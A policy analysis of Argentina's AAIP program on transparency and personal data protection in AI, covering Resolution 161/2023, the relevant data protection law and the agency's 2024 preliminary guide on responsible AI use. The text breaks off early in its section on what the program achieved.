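# Argentina's AAIP Program on Transparency and Personal Data Protection in the Use of Artificial Intelligence

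## What is the AAIP, and why did it start a program on AI in 2023?

The Agency of Access to Public Information (Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública, or AAIP) enforces two Argentine laws: one that lets people obtain information the state holds, and one that protects their personal data. In September 2023 the agency created the Program for Transparency and Personal Data Protection in the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Resolution 161/2023. The program was to track AI regulation, involve outsiders in policy, and train and guide public bodies and companies. It put no new obligations on those who build or use AI, and the lawyer Diego Fernández, in *Argentina's AAIP creates AI transparency and protection of personal data program*, counts it among the country's nonbinding AI rules. Argentina had no statute on AI either, and *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a dossier from the Biblioteca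 del Congreso de la Nación (Library of Congress), still found none in February 2024. Parts of the country's older data law did apply to some automated decisions.

### One agency, two mandates

Congress created the AAIP in September 2016 as part of Law 27.275, the access to information law. The statute, the Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Derecho de acceso a la información pública* (2016), presumes that all information the state holds is public unless an exception applies. The articles printed in the Boletín Oficial, the official gazette, allow any person or company to request this information free of charge and without giving a reason. The office that receives a request must hand over the information as it holds it, but Article 5 does not oblige the office to process or classify it. This limit matters a good deal when the request is about an algorithm.

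Article 19, reproduced in the Ministerio Público Fiscal's *Cuaderno 13* (2021), makes the AAIP a self-governing body with functional autonomy inside the national executive. The AAIP was originally responsible only for access to information, while a directorate in the Ministry of Justice supervised personal data protection under a separate law, Law 25.326 of 2000. In September 2017, Decree 746/2017 rewrote article 19 to transfer that supervision to the AAIP, and a second decree confirmed the change in November. The recitals of the AAIP's *Resolución 4/2019* (2019) describe the transfer.

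The recorded reason for the AAIP's double mandate is administrative. In the recitals of Decree 746, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional (the national executive) held that the Chief of Cabinet, the minister who coordinates the government, should be responsible for both access to information and the data protection law. The AAIP is within the Chief of Cabinet's area of government. The double mandate therefore came from a government reorganization, not Congress's original design, and nobody devised it with AI in mind. It still suits the subject, because when a public office uses an algorithm on people's data, the public has an interest in knowing how the system works, and the people in the data have an interest in what happens to them. These interests can conflict, since publishing too much about a system may expose the people whose records it uses.

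One director runs the agency for five years and can serve a second term. The executive proposes a candidate, publishes the candidate's background and holds a public hearing before making the appointment. Beatriz Anchorena had her hearing on 25 February 2022, and the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Decreto 110/2022* (2022) appointed her on 9 March and accepted her resignation as an undersecretary in the Chief of Cabinet's office. The agency's autonomy therefore rests more on the fixed term and the open procedure than on distance between its head and the government. Her candidacy had wider backing, though, with 74 endorsements from civil society groups, universities, specialists and deputies of several parties, according to the AAIP's *Informe de Gestión*, its management report for 2022.

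That November the agency reorganized itself into three national directorates for access to information, personal data protection, and the evaluation of transparency policies. The last two later developed the AI program together.

### Three terms and an example

An automated decision system (abbreviated SDA in Argentine documents) makes or supports decisions using fixed rules or AI. Suppose a housing office uses software to score subsidy applicants on their income, debts and payment history. The software is an automated decision system even if it only adds up points by a formula and an official signs every refusal.

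Algorithmic transparency here means that the office discloses that it uses the software, what the software is for, what data go into it and how it arrives at a score. Active transparency, a broader and older idea, is the duty of public bodies to publish certain information without waiting for a request. The AAIP's list of what such bodies publish includes administrative acts, audits, permits and concessions, and officials' gifts and travel. If the housing office posts a description of its scoring software on its website before anyone asks, it provides algorithmic transparency through active transparency.

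### What binding law already said about automated decisions

The oldest rule is article 20 of Law 25.326, the Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Ley de Protección de los Datos Personales* (2000). Under this article, court decisions and administrative acts that involve assessing human conduct cannot be based solely on the result of computerized processing that defines a person's profile or personality. An act that breaks the rule is void, and the authority cannot correct the defect afterwards.

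If the housing office turned down an applicant based only on her score, she could therefore ask a court to annul the refusal. She would have to show that the refusal judged her conduct and that the score amounted to a profile. She would probably have a case if the score was based on her payment history, but probably not if a formula only compared her income with a threshold.

The article covers only courts and the administration, so banks, employers, insurers and online platforms fall outside it. Because of the words "only basis", an office can easily avoid the rule by having an official approve each result, and the article sets no standard for how closely that official must look. It also gives people no right to an explanation or to a new decision by a human. The remedy is annulment, which helps only those who already know or suspect that a computer made the decision.

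Articles 14 and 15 of the same law give people a more general right to access their own data. A person can send a request to any public database, or to a private one that exists to provide reports, and the holder has ten calendar days to answer. Access is free once every six months. The holder must answer clearly and, where necessary, explain the terms it uses in language an average person can follow.

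In January 2019 the AAIP, then under its director Eduardo Bertoni, built on that last requirement. Resolution 4/2019 approved a set of criteria for applying the data protection law. Criterion 2 in its annex, the AAIP's *Criterios orientadores e indicadores de mejores prácticas* (2019), covers decisions that the party responsible for a database makes solely by automated processing. If such a decision has harmful legal effects on a person or significantly affects them for the worse, they may ask for an explanation of the logic behind it. Although the title calls them "guiding criteria", article 1 of the resolution makes them mandatory for everyone subject to Law 25.326, including private companies. If a bank's software rejects a customer's loan application, for example, she can ask how it reached that result, a right that article 20 does not give her.

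Criterion 2 does not give her the right to refuse an automated decision, contest it or have a person review it. The bank does not have to tell her that software made the decision, so she has to find that out before she can ask for an explanation. Like article 20, the criterion applies only to fully automated decisions. It also does not specify how detailed an explanation must be, so the bank could give a vague one. The legal basis is also weaker than it looks. Article 15 refers to explaining terms, which the AAIP interpreted as a duty to explain the logic of a decision, but a court might read the article more narrowly.

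The consent requirement does little to fill these gaps when the state handles personal data. Under Article 5 of Law 25.326, public authorities do not need consent for data they collect to carry out their functions. Criterion 5 of the 2019 annex also lets public bodies share personal data with one another without consent if the data were lawfully obtained, serve a purpose within the recipient's powers and are limited to what that purpose requires.

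All of these protections are for a person who has already received a decision. A journalist or researcher who wants to know which public offices use scoring software, and how it works, has to rely on Law 27.275. Under the limit in article 5, an office must release a technical description of its software if it has one and no exception applies, but it has no duty to write one. Lawyers looking for rules on algorithmic decisions by the state have to gather them from scattered texts. Antik's *Controles jurídicos sobre las decisiones algorítmicas de la Administración pública*, for example, considers the data protection law alongside decrees on modernizing the state and digitizing its procedures.

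### The setting in 2023

By 2023, several bodies had issued texts on AI, almost all of them non-binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sets economic policy standards, adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019, and Argentina took part as a partner country. Under it, governments and organizations should put people's interests first when designing AI systems and make someone responsible for the systems' proper functioning. In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations organization for education, science and culture, including Argentina, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Both recommendations are political commitments by governments, and Argentine citizens cannot enforce them in court.

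On 1 June 2023, Argentina's Undersecretariat of Information Technologies, part of the Chief of Cabinet's office, approved a manual called "Recommendations for a Reliable AI". The Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información's *Disposición 2/2023* (2023), which approved the manual, cites the UNESCO recommendation as a precedent. The manual, the Secretaría de Innovación Pública's *Recomendaciones para una Inteligencia Artificial Fiable*, is for people in the public sector who lead AI projects, develop systems or buy them from suppliers. It advises them to assemble a team from several disciplines, ask whether the problem needs AI at all, decide how humans will control the system, and hold a "premortem", an exercise in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works out why. Although the disposition was a formal legal act, the manual was advice that public bodies could ignore,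 and it was not written for companies.

At the end of June 2023, President Alberto Fernández sent Congress a data protection bill that the AAIP had drafted. According to the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Mensaje* (2023), which accompanied the bill, the agency held eleven round tables and a public consultation in 2022, received 173 contributions from 123 participants, and revised 43 of the draft's 76 articles in response. The *Mensaje* argued that the existing law, from 2000, could no longer cope with changes in technology. It also noted that fines still ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 pesos because nobody had updated them in more than twenty years.

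Article 31 of the bill would have closed most of the gaps in the existing rules on automated decisions:

- It covered public and private decisions based "solely or partially" on automated processing, and it defined partial automation as a process without significant human intervention. An official who merely signs off a score would no longer have put the decision out of reach.
- People could demand a review by a human being, and clear information on the criteria and procedures behind the decision.
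- If a company withheld that information as a trade secret, the supervisory authority could audit the processing for discrimination, error or bias.

But a bill binds nobody, and Congress had not passed it when the AAIP launched its program.

The government set up its Interministerial Roundtable on AI in September 2023, slightly too late to have prompted the program. Resolution 161/2023 appeared in the official gazette on 4 September, according to Baker McKenzie's *New program promotes transparency and protection of personal data* (2023). The Chief of Cabinet signed the Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros' *Decisión Administrativa 750/2023* (2023) three days later. It created the Roundtable to design an AI strategy for the whole executive, but provided no spending and imposed no duties on anyone outside government. The members were the Chief of Cabinet's office, seven ministries and the presidency's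 Secretariat of Strategic Affairs. The AAIP, which enforced the data protection law, was not a member, though the coordinators could invite it, as they could any public or private body.

### The agency's reasons

The timing suggests that the AAIP started a program because its bill was before Congress and it could act quickly only through instruments it controlled. A program required only a resolution. The reasons the agency gave were more general.

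The AAIP started the program partly because AI was spreading quickly. Its *Guía para usar la IA de manera responsable* describes exponential growth in the use of AI across many fields. The agency wanted to accompany that growth and pay particular attention to social, economic, cultural and environmental risks, which needed study to avoid bias and discrimination. International commitments were another reason. Baker McKenzie reports that the agency designed the program with the OECD principles, the UNESCO recommendation and the June manual in mind.

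The reason given most often is the need to strengthen the state's own capacity. Marval's *Agency of Access to Public Information Creates Transparency and Personal Data Protection* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the general objective as strengthening the capacities the state needs to follow the development and use of AI while guaranteeing citizens' rights to transparency and data protection. When Anchorena presented the program, she also said that "We continue to strengthen institutional capacities" to build transparency and data protection into the development and use of AI.

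The phrase was not new for her. The agency's strategic plan for 2022 to 2026 already included wider regulatory capacities and regular training to keep staff up to date with technology. El Cronista reported that, during the debate over the data protection bill, she argued that transparency policy should go beyond fighting corruption and support an active state that improves people's lives. That view helps explain why the agency, which can issue binding rules on personal data, chose to begin its work on AI with study, participation and training.

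## What did Resolution 161/2023 plan to do?

The plan, set out in Annex I of Resolution 161/2023, has a general objective, a set of aims, and three components with their activities. Sources disagree on the resolution's date. The Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación says it was issued on 30 August 2023 and published on 4 September, on page 17 of the official gazette. Beccar Varela, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *Resolution No. 161/2023*, a circular from the law firm Beccar Varela, give 30 August as the publication date, probably because they confused the two dates. A footnote in the AAIP's 2024 *Guía para entidades públicas y privadas en materia de Transparencia* gives 26 August, a Saturday, but cites the same gazette of 4 September. The Library's dates are the most plausible, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the content of the plan.

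### Objective and aims

Under the general objective, the state was to "accompany" (*acompañar*) AI in both the public and private sectors through analysis, regulation and stronger capacities. Marval translates the verb as "follow". In either version it is a modest word for an agency with enforcement powers. The objective does mention regulation, but the specific aims reduce this to helping people prepare proposals:

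- research the implications of AI from several standpoints, including the social, the economic and the effects on work;
- build knowledge of good practices, lessons and recommendations on transparency, algorithmic transparency and data protection;
- strengthen the institutions that have a key part in putting AI to use;
- promote participatory processes for drafting AI regulation in Argentina.

Cervio and Roth (2023), two partners at Baker McKenzie, report the first aim, and Marval reports the others. The research aim goes well beyond the agency's two laws, since neither gives it authority over employment or the economy.

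Legislators were also drafting AI regulation by then. The Library's list of bills includes one from Senator Juan Carlos Romero, dated 14 August 2023, to set controls and guiding principles for AI systems, and one from Deputy Victoria Morales Gorleri, dated June, on AI research, development and use. The AAIP could not pass a law itself, so any proposal from its participatory process would have needed a sponsor in the executive or Congress. The agency had developed a proposal this way once before, through the consultation on its data protection bill.

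### The three components

Marval lists the main lines of action without dividing them among the components. The AAIP places monitoring regulation and promoting algorithmic transparency under the Observatory on AI, and training and public campaigns under the strengthening of capacities. Beccar Varela and colleagues connect the Multidisciplinary Advisory Council with governance and participation. The table lists each remaining activity under the component that fits it best. None of these accounts defines a finished result, so the last column gives what an outsider could reasonably expect to find.

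| Component | Activity | What finished work would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory on AI | Monitoring AI regulation in the region and the world | Dated public updates on new rules, country by country |
| Observatory on AI | Documenting automated decision systems | A list of systems in use, with the purpose, data and responsible office for each |
| Observatory on AI | Publishing transparency criteria on the National Transparency Portal | A text on the portal that tells public bodies what to disclose about a system |
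| Governance and social participation | Mapping key actors, including those outside government | A directory of offices, companies, civil society groups and experts, with their roles |
| Governance and social participation | Working with other government bodies on technology and law | Agreements, minutes or joint documents |
| Governance and social participation | Creating the Multidisciplinary Advisory Council | An act that names members and sets rules, followed by meetings and written advice |
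| Governance and social participation | Developing strategies on the effects of AI with outside participants | A draft, the contributions to it, and a final text |
| Strengthening of capacities | Writing a good-practice guide for public and private entities | A final guide that anyone can download |
| Strengthening of capacities | Training and technical assistance | Course materials, attendance by institution, and a record of the advice given |
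| Strengthening of capacities | Awareness, media literacy and information literacy campaigns | Materials for the general public and figures on how many people they reached |

The agency could do the Observatory's monitoring largely by itself. According to the AAIP, by June 2024 it belonged to the Ibero-American networks for data protection and for transparency and to the Global Privacy Assembly, and was an observer on the Council of Europe's AI committee. It would get much of the news about foreign rules through these bodies.

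Documenting automated decision systems is harder because other offices hold the facts. If a housing office used software to score applicants, for example, only that office could explain how the software turned their records into scores. The transparency criteria could serve as a template for the entries. But the agency could publish the criteria without documenting any systems, so finding them on the portal would not show that the inventory existed. Marval also describes only the criteria as going on the portal, and it is unclear whether the agency meant to make the documentation public.

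It is also unclear which systems the AAIP would document. The AAIP says the program is for institutions that use automated decision systems with AI applications, but the line of action Marval describes covers automated decision systems in general. The AAIP might therefore document a housing office's simple points formula, even though the office is outside the program's stated audience.

Sources describe the governance component differently. In the 2024 guide, the AAIP mentions only joint work with government bodies, although "social participation" is in the component's name. Beccar Varela and colleagues give more weight to outsiders, writing that the program promotes the creation of the Advisory Council, with experts in the field, to build consensus and agreements on policy for particular sectors. IAPP (2023), a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, instead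 quotes the phrase "institutionalization of the Multidisciplinary Advisory Council" as something the program "could include". Both accounts of the council describe an intention. Someone would still have had to choose its members, decide how often they met and determine whether the agency had to respond to their advice.

The participatory strategies come closest to rulemaking. Marval describes them as strategies for the impact of AI use, while Beccar Varela and colleagues describe regulatory strategies to address violations of rights and prevent harm. Under the second description, the agency and outside participants would have worked out what the state should do when the use of an AI system harms someone or violates their rights. Binding law in 2023 covered this only in part.

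The agency also had an existing channel to the provinces. Anchorena presided over the Federal Council for Transparency. The AAIP's *Lineamientos para la formulación de un Plan de Protección de Datos Personales* (2023) lists members from Buenos Aires, Neuquén, Santa Fe and elsewhere on the council's working commission for data governance and privacy. A list of official functions on Argentina.gob.ar includes arranging training, technical assistance and research with the council's members. The program could have used this channel to reach provincial offices that run their own software.

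Strengthening capacities was the part of the program that depended least on outside cooperation, because the agency could write a guide and offer courses whenever it had the staff. The campaigns were the main activity for the general public, including the people whom the systems score. Attendance figures would be evidence that training took place, but only weak evidence that it built capacity. Better evidence would be, for example, a ministry writing disclosure terms into a software contract after its staff took the course.

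### Who was in charge, and with what means

Cervio and Roth report that the agency assigned its national directorates for transparency policy evaluation and personal data protection to carry out, monitor and evaluate the program. By June 2024, Luciana Carpinacci headed the first and Violeta Paulero the second.

The choice of directorates brought together relevant expertise. Carpinacci's included the active transparency unit, which would be well suited to work on the portal criteria, and Paulero's included one unit for privacy promotion and another for oversight and regulation. But the arrangement may also have discouraged companies from being candid, because a company that asked the program for technical assistance would be describing its data practices to the directorate that supervises them. The two directorates also had to evaluate their own work, and none of the accounts mentions an outside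 evaluator.

Marval, Cervio and Roth, Beccar Varela and colleagues, the IAPP item and the AAIP's own description in the guide also don't mention a budget, dedicated staff, deadlines, indicators or a duty to report results. These omissions are better evidence that the resolution set no deadlines for companies than that it provided no staff or money. Law firms write such notes for clients, who care about deadlines, so a deadline for companies would very probably have appeared in at least one of them. Clients care less about internal staffing and money, so the lawyers could easily have left them out.

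The guide gives a rough idea of the staff by crediting a working team of four people, with the two directors as methodological coordinators and Anchorena as general coordinator. It is unknown how much of their time went to the program. If the plan had no deadlines or indicators, the agency could leave an activity undone for years without formally missing a target.

### What the program could require

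An AAIP resolution can bind outsiders, as the agency's 2019 resolution setting mandatory data protection criteria did. The program was non-binding because Resolution 161/2023 gave tasks to the agency's own directorates. Other parts of the executive had also used programs this way. In November 2021, for example, the Secretariat of Strategic Affairs created an "Artificial Intelligence Program" to support the Economic and Social Council in promoting technological skills, according to the Library's list.

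In July 2025 the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (2025) still listed Resolution 161/2023 among the rules in force. The directorates therefore still had their mandate, but this did not imply that ministries or companies had any obligations to them under the program.

Under the program, the AAIP could invite a ministry to a course, ask it to describe its software, or recommend that it publish the description, but it could not penalize a ministry that declined. The agency's power to compel came from the two laws it enforces. It could act against the housing office for ignoring an information request or mishandling applicants' data, but not for ignoring the program's advice on scoring software.

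Companies were in much the same position. A bank, for example, could disregard the good-practice guide without penalty, but it still had to follow the 2019 criteria. It could also be liable for damage. In the Library's view, the general rules of the Civil and Commercial Code and the consumer protection law, Law 24.240, both apply to harm from AI.

The AAIP would have needed a further legal act to make a recommendation binding. It could probably have covered some matters, such as how much detail an explanation must contain, with another resolution interpreting the data protection law. A general right to human review of automated decisions would have been much harder to derive from that law, and the agency had put it in a bill for Congress instead.

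### Was it right to start with non-binding work?

Anchorena presented safeguards as a condition for making good use of AI. She said in the IAPP item that "we must provide greater security and legitimacy to take advantage of and enhance" its use. The 2024 guide argues that advice can reach developers before a system harms anyone, whereas the remedies in the data protection law mostly come afterwards.

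The lawyers who wrote about the launch were either neutral or welcoming. Cervio and Roth, like Beccar Varela and colleagues, described the program without judging it. Fernández saw it as a new space for reflection and wanted industry and technical experts to take part, so that the agency would know their needs and the results would favor development and innovation. Marval published almost the same words, but Fernández is a partner there, so the two endorsements are not independent. A firm that advises companies also has reason to like a process in which companies are heard before anyone regulates them. Still, the point about expertise is a good one, because an agency that does not know which systems are in use, or how they work, is likely to write poor rules for them.

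People who thought the law itself was inadequate argued against stopping at non-binding work. In February 2024 the Library's researchers called the existing statutes related to AI incomplete or obsolete for dealing with the subject as a whole. They inferred "a clear need" for modern legislation, either by amending current laws or by passing a general law on digital services. They did not criticize the program in particular, but they counted it among the existing measures and still found the framework inadequate. The AAIP evidently agreed that guidance was not enough, since it had drafted a bill with enforceable rights before it created the program. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about what an agency should do while it waits for binding rules.

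The voluntary approach looks weakest as a way to document automated decision systems. An office with a crude or unfair system has good reason not to describe it, unlike an office that is proud of its software. A voluntary inventory would therefore tend to miss the systems that most need attention, and the agency would have trouble telling how many it had missed.

Buenos Aires Province later adopted binding AI rules for its own administration. El Cronista reported that any provincial public body that designs, buys or deploys AI must meet standards of security, transparency, fairness, sustainability and human control, and that compliance can be audited. The recitals of an AI text from the province cite Resolution 161/2023 among the country's earlier steps. Recitals often list precedents as a formality, though, so the citation is only weak evidence that the AAIP's program influenced the province.

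## How did the program lead to the 2024 guide, and what does the guide recommend?

The program's capacity-building component included a good-practice guide for public and private entities, which became the 2024 guide. Its opening pages describe the program and its three components, and "the program's team" thanks four people for their comments. Three of the four were directors at the agency, so mostly insiders seem to have read the draft before publication. In the introduction, the AAIP presents the guide as part of its work to help people in both sectors understand what AI changes in automated decisions. The law firm Marval's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI* also places the guide within the program.

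### A preliminary version

The guide's suggested citation dates it to June 2024. The text fits that date, since it mentions a Council of Europe convention on AI adopted on 17 May 2024 and says the convention will open for signature on 5 September. The agency published the guide in September, but sources disagree on the day. Digital Policy Alert's *Argentina*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives 16 September, and Baker McKenzie's *Argentina* gives 17 September. Beccar Varela's *Normative alert* (2024) gives 27 September, when the government posted the guide on its website. The consultation opened the same day, so 27 September is probably the date of the announcement.

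The guide's cover labels it a "preliminary version", and anyone could email comments to the agency until 30 October 2024, according to Werner (2024), in *Argentine AAIP Releases New Guidelines for Responsible AI Use*. Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the close of the consultation. There is no sign of a final version, published comments or a reply from the agency by December 2026, although a revised file on a government website would be easy to miss. For its data protection bill, by contrast, the agency had reported how many contributions it received and how many articles it changed.

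A final version would have shown what outsiders objected to and could have corrected some errors. For example, one footnote gives 13 March 2024 as the date the European Union's AI law took effect, but that was the date the European Parliament approved it, as the annex correctly states.

The agency wrote that it would expand and update the guide, and there are now new international standards to take into account. The Ibero-American data protection network approved these standards on AI and personal data in November 2026, according to AEPD's *La Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos aprueba unos Estándares internacionales pioneros* (2026), a press release from Spain's data protection authority. The AAIP sat on the network's executive committee when it wrote the guide, which cites the network's 2019 recommendations.

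### Who it is for, and what counts as AI

The AAIP wrote the guide for suppliers and developers of AI systems, for governments, public bodies and companies that use them, for universities that study their effects, and for civil society groups that defend people's rights.

The guide treats AI systems as one type of automated decision system. A simple system follows fixed rules and performs the same routine task each time. An AI system may also contain rules, but it can recognize patterns and improve by learning from data. The housing office's points formula is a simple system, but a model that learned from past applications whom to accept would be an AI system.

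A diagram that the agency adapted from the OECD blurs this distinction by giving rules as an example of an AI model. An office that uses a complicated formula could therefore classify the formula as AI or not under the guide. The guide's most practical tool, a sheet of information to publish about each system, is for AI systems, so an office that decides its formula is not AI could conclude that it has nothing to publish.

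The guide emphasizes inference, the step in which a trained model draws conclusions or makes predictions from new data. A model might infer people's political preferences from the books they buy online, or their feelings from their social media posts. The AAIP also gives the example of access to social programs based on data from government agencies, credit databases, and work and health records. The agency warns that such inferences can affect people's rights and privacy, public policy, and trust in institutions.

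That emphasis makes sense for a data protection authority. Consent works best for data that people knowingly hand over, but an inference creates new information about them later, often without their knowledge. The guide does not say directly whether an inferred score is personal data, but its examples include credit history and performance ratings, so an applicant's eligibility score would presumably count.

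### The principles

The guide takes seven data protection principles from Law 25.326: lawfulness, consent, purpose, data quality, security, confidentiality and minimization (collecting only the data needed for a specific purpose). It recommends "reinforced responsibility" for sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions, with stronger security and tighter limits on access, use and circulation.

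The AAIP describes transparency as both a process and a result. The process is the set of procedures an organization uses to make information available, and the result is that people can see its aims, resources, actions and outcomes. In the guide, algorithmic transparency also includes a way for people to question what a system produces, so publishing a description is not enough.

Explainability is an organization's ability to tell people clearly how its model reaches a particular decision. The agency acknowledges that this is almost impossible for some complex models. It does not say whether public bodies should avoid using such models to decide on people's rights, which is a serious omission for anyone choosing software for a benefits office.

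### The four stages, with an example

The main part of the guide follows an AI system through four stages, based on OECD definitions. Suppose a fictional housing office wants to use a model to decide who qualifies for a rent subsidy.

In the design stage, the office defines what the model is for, who is responsible for each area, what the project will cost and how to manage its risks. The AAIP recommends a diverse team from several disciplines and, where appropriate, advice from independent experts or universities. The office then assesses the project's impact on data protection. The AAIP generally expects this of organizations that process large volumes of data, handle sensitive data or systematically profile people by automated means, as the office would do with its applicants.

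For the method, the guide refers to a 2020 manual by the Argentine and Uruguayan data protection authorities. The office lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do, and combines the two in a risk matrix. If the project is high risk, the agency thinks the office should probably reject the design and start again.

A wrongful refusal would rank high for harm, because the 2020 manual lists medium- or long-term financial difficulties as an example of high impact. It could also be fairly likely, since a model trained on officials' past decisions might reject people with informal jobs more often than others if the officials had done so. The office could let the model approve applicants but send every possible refusal to an official.

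The office also has to determine its legal basis for using the data, which is normally consent, though the guide notes an exception for state bodies carrying out their own functions. The office should leave out sensitive data it does not need. For example, it might need disability records if disability gives applicants priority, but it would struggle to justify collecting full medical histories. It should also decide how long to keep the rest and enter the database in the National Registry of Databases.

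During verification and validation, the office tests the model before anyone depends on it. The AAIP recommends keeping separate data for training, testing and validation, recording where the data came from, and documenting how the team dealt with any bias or quality problems. The tests can start with anonymized data, then use pseudonymized data (records with names replaced by codes), and then real data in a controlled environment. The housing office could run the model on old applications kept out of the training data, and compare wrongful refusals among women, people with disabilities and people with informal jobs. The guide sets no error rate or level of bias at which the office should stop, so the office would have to choose its own limits.

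The agency also suggests publishing an "ethical commitment" document at this stage. It would identify who decided to use the system, who validates the data, who manually monitors its behavior, and who answers questions and complaints and handles incidents. This is one of the guide's more useful ideas because it makes it harder for an office to blame a bad decision on the software.

Implementation means installing the system and putting it into use. Before hiring a cloud provider, the office should check its security and whether auditors could trace what the system did and who was responsible for each action. The contract should require the provider to return or delete the data when the contract ends. The office should test the system with users, document the results, and start with a pilot, perhaps in one district.

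The AAIP recommends giving applicants a plain-language privacy policy that explains why the office processes their data, what data it collects, how long it keeps them, who else receives them, what rights people have, and how to complain to the agency. It also recommends labeling results and decisions that come from AI. The office would then disclose in a refusal letter that a model was involved, which the 2019 criteria do not require.

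Once the system is running, the office has to keep checking it, because models degrade or become outdated. High inflation, for instance, could quickly make a model trained on last year's incomes misjudge this year's applicants. The agency recommends continuous monitoring, internal and external audits, repeated impact assessments (usually once a year), a data protection officer and staff training. The office should tell the public about new versions and report ethical or security incidents to the competent authority. It should also let people speak to a human if they lack the necessary devices or prefer to.

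### The transparency sheet

At the operation stage, the guide also provides a sheet with 19 items for an organization to publish about its system. The AAIP developed the items from work in the Alliance for Algorithmic Transparency, a Latin American group of public bodies, academics and civil society organizations of which it is a member. The items fall into three groups:

- General information, including the system's purpose, how it works, the benefits or rights it affects, how humans supervise it, how people can challenge a result, who is responsible for it and who supplied it.
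- Technical information, including the type of AI, the level of risk, the data that go in and come out, the source of the data, and whether the servers belong to the organization or to a local or foreign provider.
- Information on contact with the public, including whether people know they are dealing with a machine and whether they can reach a human instead.

An applicant could learn from the housing office's sheet where her data came from and how to contest a refusal, but not how often the model makes mistakes, because the sheet has no item for error rates or bias test results. The "level of risk" item is unclear because the guide presents both the matrix from the 2020 manual and the European Union's four risk categories without specifying which to use on the sheet. Two offices with similar models could therefore report different levels.

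### What is law and what is advice

Some of the guide's recommendations restate duties that already existed, while others go further. The table sorts the main ones.

| Recommendation | Status when the guide appeared | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use data lawfully and for a stated purpose, keep them accurate, and delete them when no longer needed | Binding | Law 25.326 |
| Register the database | Binding | Law 25.326 |
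| Answer requests to see, correct or delete data | Binding | Law 25.326 |
| Explain the logic of a fully automated decision that seriously harms someone | Binding, on request | The AAIP's 2019 criteria |
| Release existing information about a public body's system | Binding, on request, unless an exception applies | Law 27.275 |
| Assess impact, appoint a data protection officer, carry out audits | Advice | The accountability principle, central to the 2023 bill |
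| Publish the transparency sheet and the ethical commitment, and label AI results | Advice | Good practice and international standards |
| Offer human review of fully or partly automated decisions | Proposal | The 2023 bill |

Readers could easily miss these differences, because the guide often uses "must" for both duties and advice. It puts the bill's additional rights under the heading "new rights" but describes them in the present tense, as if they already applied. They were still proposals two years later. In September 2026, *Protección de datos*, by the Latin American digital rights organization Derechos Digitales, described Argentina's data protection legislation as more than two decades out of date.

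The guide recommends that someone monitor the system and that the public be able to reach a person, but it doesn't recommend a right to have an official reconsider a refusal. That right appears only in the guide's accounts of the 2023 bill and of Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty. Argentina ratified the treaty in April 2023, but it was not yet in force when the AAIP wrote the guide.

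The guide also leaves out article 20 of Law 25.326, which prohibits judging people's conduct solely by a computer-generated profile. The omission is surprising because article 20 applies directly to public bodies. The housing office could follow every step in the guide and let its model refuse applicants automatically, only for a court to annul the refusals later. The agency would do well to correct this omission first in any final version.

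### What it adds to the 2023 recommendations

The AAIP says that the guide builds on the government's "Recommendations for a Reliable AI" and goes deeper into transparency and data protection. A note by the law firm Allende & Brea, *Guide for Public and Private Entities on Transparency and Data Protection*, also treats the Recommendations as a precedent. The guide has the same four stages as that earlier manual and takes its list of technical biases from it. These include perception bias, where the data overrepresent or underrepresent some groups, and activation bias, where people use a system's results in a biased way.

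The guide mainly widens the audience to include companies and adds detail on personal data at each stage. It explains where Law 25.326 applies to AI projects and gives the people who run them a standard list of what to publish.

The guide doesn't replace the manual, though, because it lacks the Secretaría de Innovación Pública's advice to ask first whether the problem needs AI. This could be the most important step for the housing office, because a points formula would be easier to explain to applicants and might work just as well. An office would therefore do best to start with the manual and turn to the guide once it has decided to use AI.

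Other public bodies have continued to write their own guidance. Bertolotti reports in *Nación aprobó una guía de control para regular la Inteligencia Artificial* that SIGEN, the national government's internal audit office, approved a control guide for AI in public bodies. The guide is meant to reduce operational, security and legal risks.

### Reception

Most of the published reaction came from law firms, which mainly summarized the guide for clients and did not test whether its advice works. In Marcasur's *Ensuring Responsible AI Use*, Estudio Chaloupka called the guide comprehensive. Beccar Varela highlighted the impact assessments and multidisciplinary teams, and noted that the agency admits explainability can be technically difficult.

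In *Argentina Releases Guidelines for Responsible AI Implementation* (2024), World Law Group welcomed the guide as a first step toward a regulatory framework, but argued that its impact would depend largely on how organizations applied it and on continued feedback from those involved. It wanted users, developers, companies and government bodies to report how the recommendations worked in practice. Given that emphasis on feedback, the lack of any published response to the consultation is disappointing.

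JURIST's *Why Argentina’s Pioneering Privacy Law Is Now Playing Defense Against AI* (2025), a commentary on the data protection law as a whole, makes the more basic criticism that enforcement has historically been limited and that the AAIP now gives guidance more than it imposes sanctions. If that is right, even the binding parts of the guide may have little effect on organizations that choose to ignore them.

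One case from 2026 suggests that use of the guide had not become routine in the national government. iProfesional's *El proyecto de IA del Gobierno abre un debate sobre privacidad* (2026) reported in July that the government had launched an AI platform called Gemelo Digital Social (Social Digital Twin), and that it was unclear how the platform worked or what data it collected. The transparency sheet has items for both. Organizations warned of possible risks to personal data. This single case is only weak evidence about other public bodies.

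## How much of the program was carried out?

By December 2026 the AAIP had published its guide, and there is evidence of some work on four of the program's other nine activities. There is no public record of any result for the remaining five, which include the inventory of automated decision systems and the Multidisciplinary Advisory Council. The agency may still have worked on them, since a meeting or a training session can easily leave no trace online. But an inventory is of little use to the public unless people can find it, so the lack of a record is stronger evidence of inaction on the Observatory on AI than on the training.

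### What the agency reported

The AAIP's management reports should be the best source, but the report for 2022 predates the program. According to Marval's *Agency of Access to Public Information Publishes 2023 Annual Report* (2024), the report for 2023 lists the "formalization" of the program among the year's achievements and mentions that the agency joined the Alliance for Algorithmic Transparency that year as a government partner.

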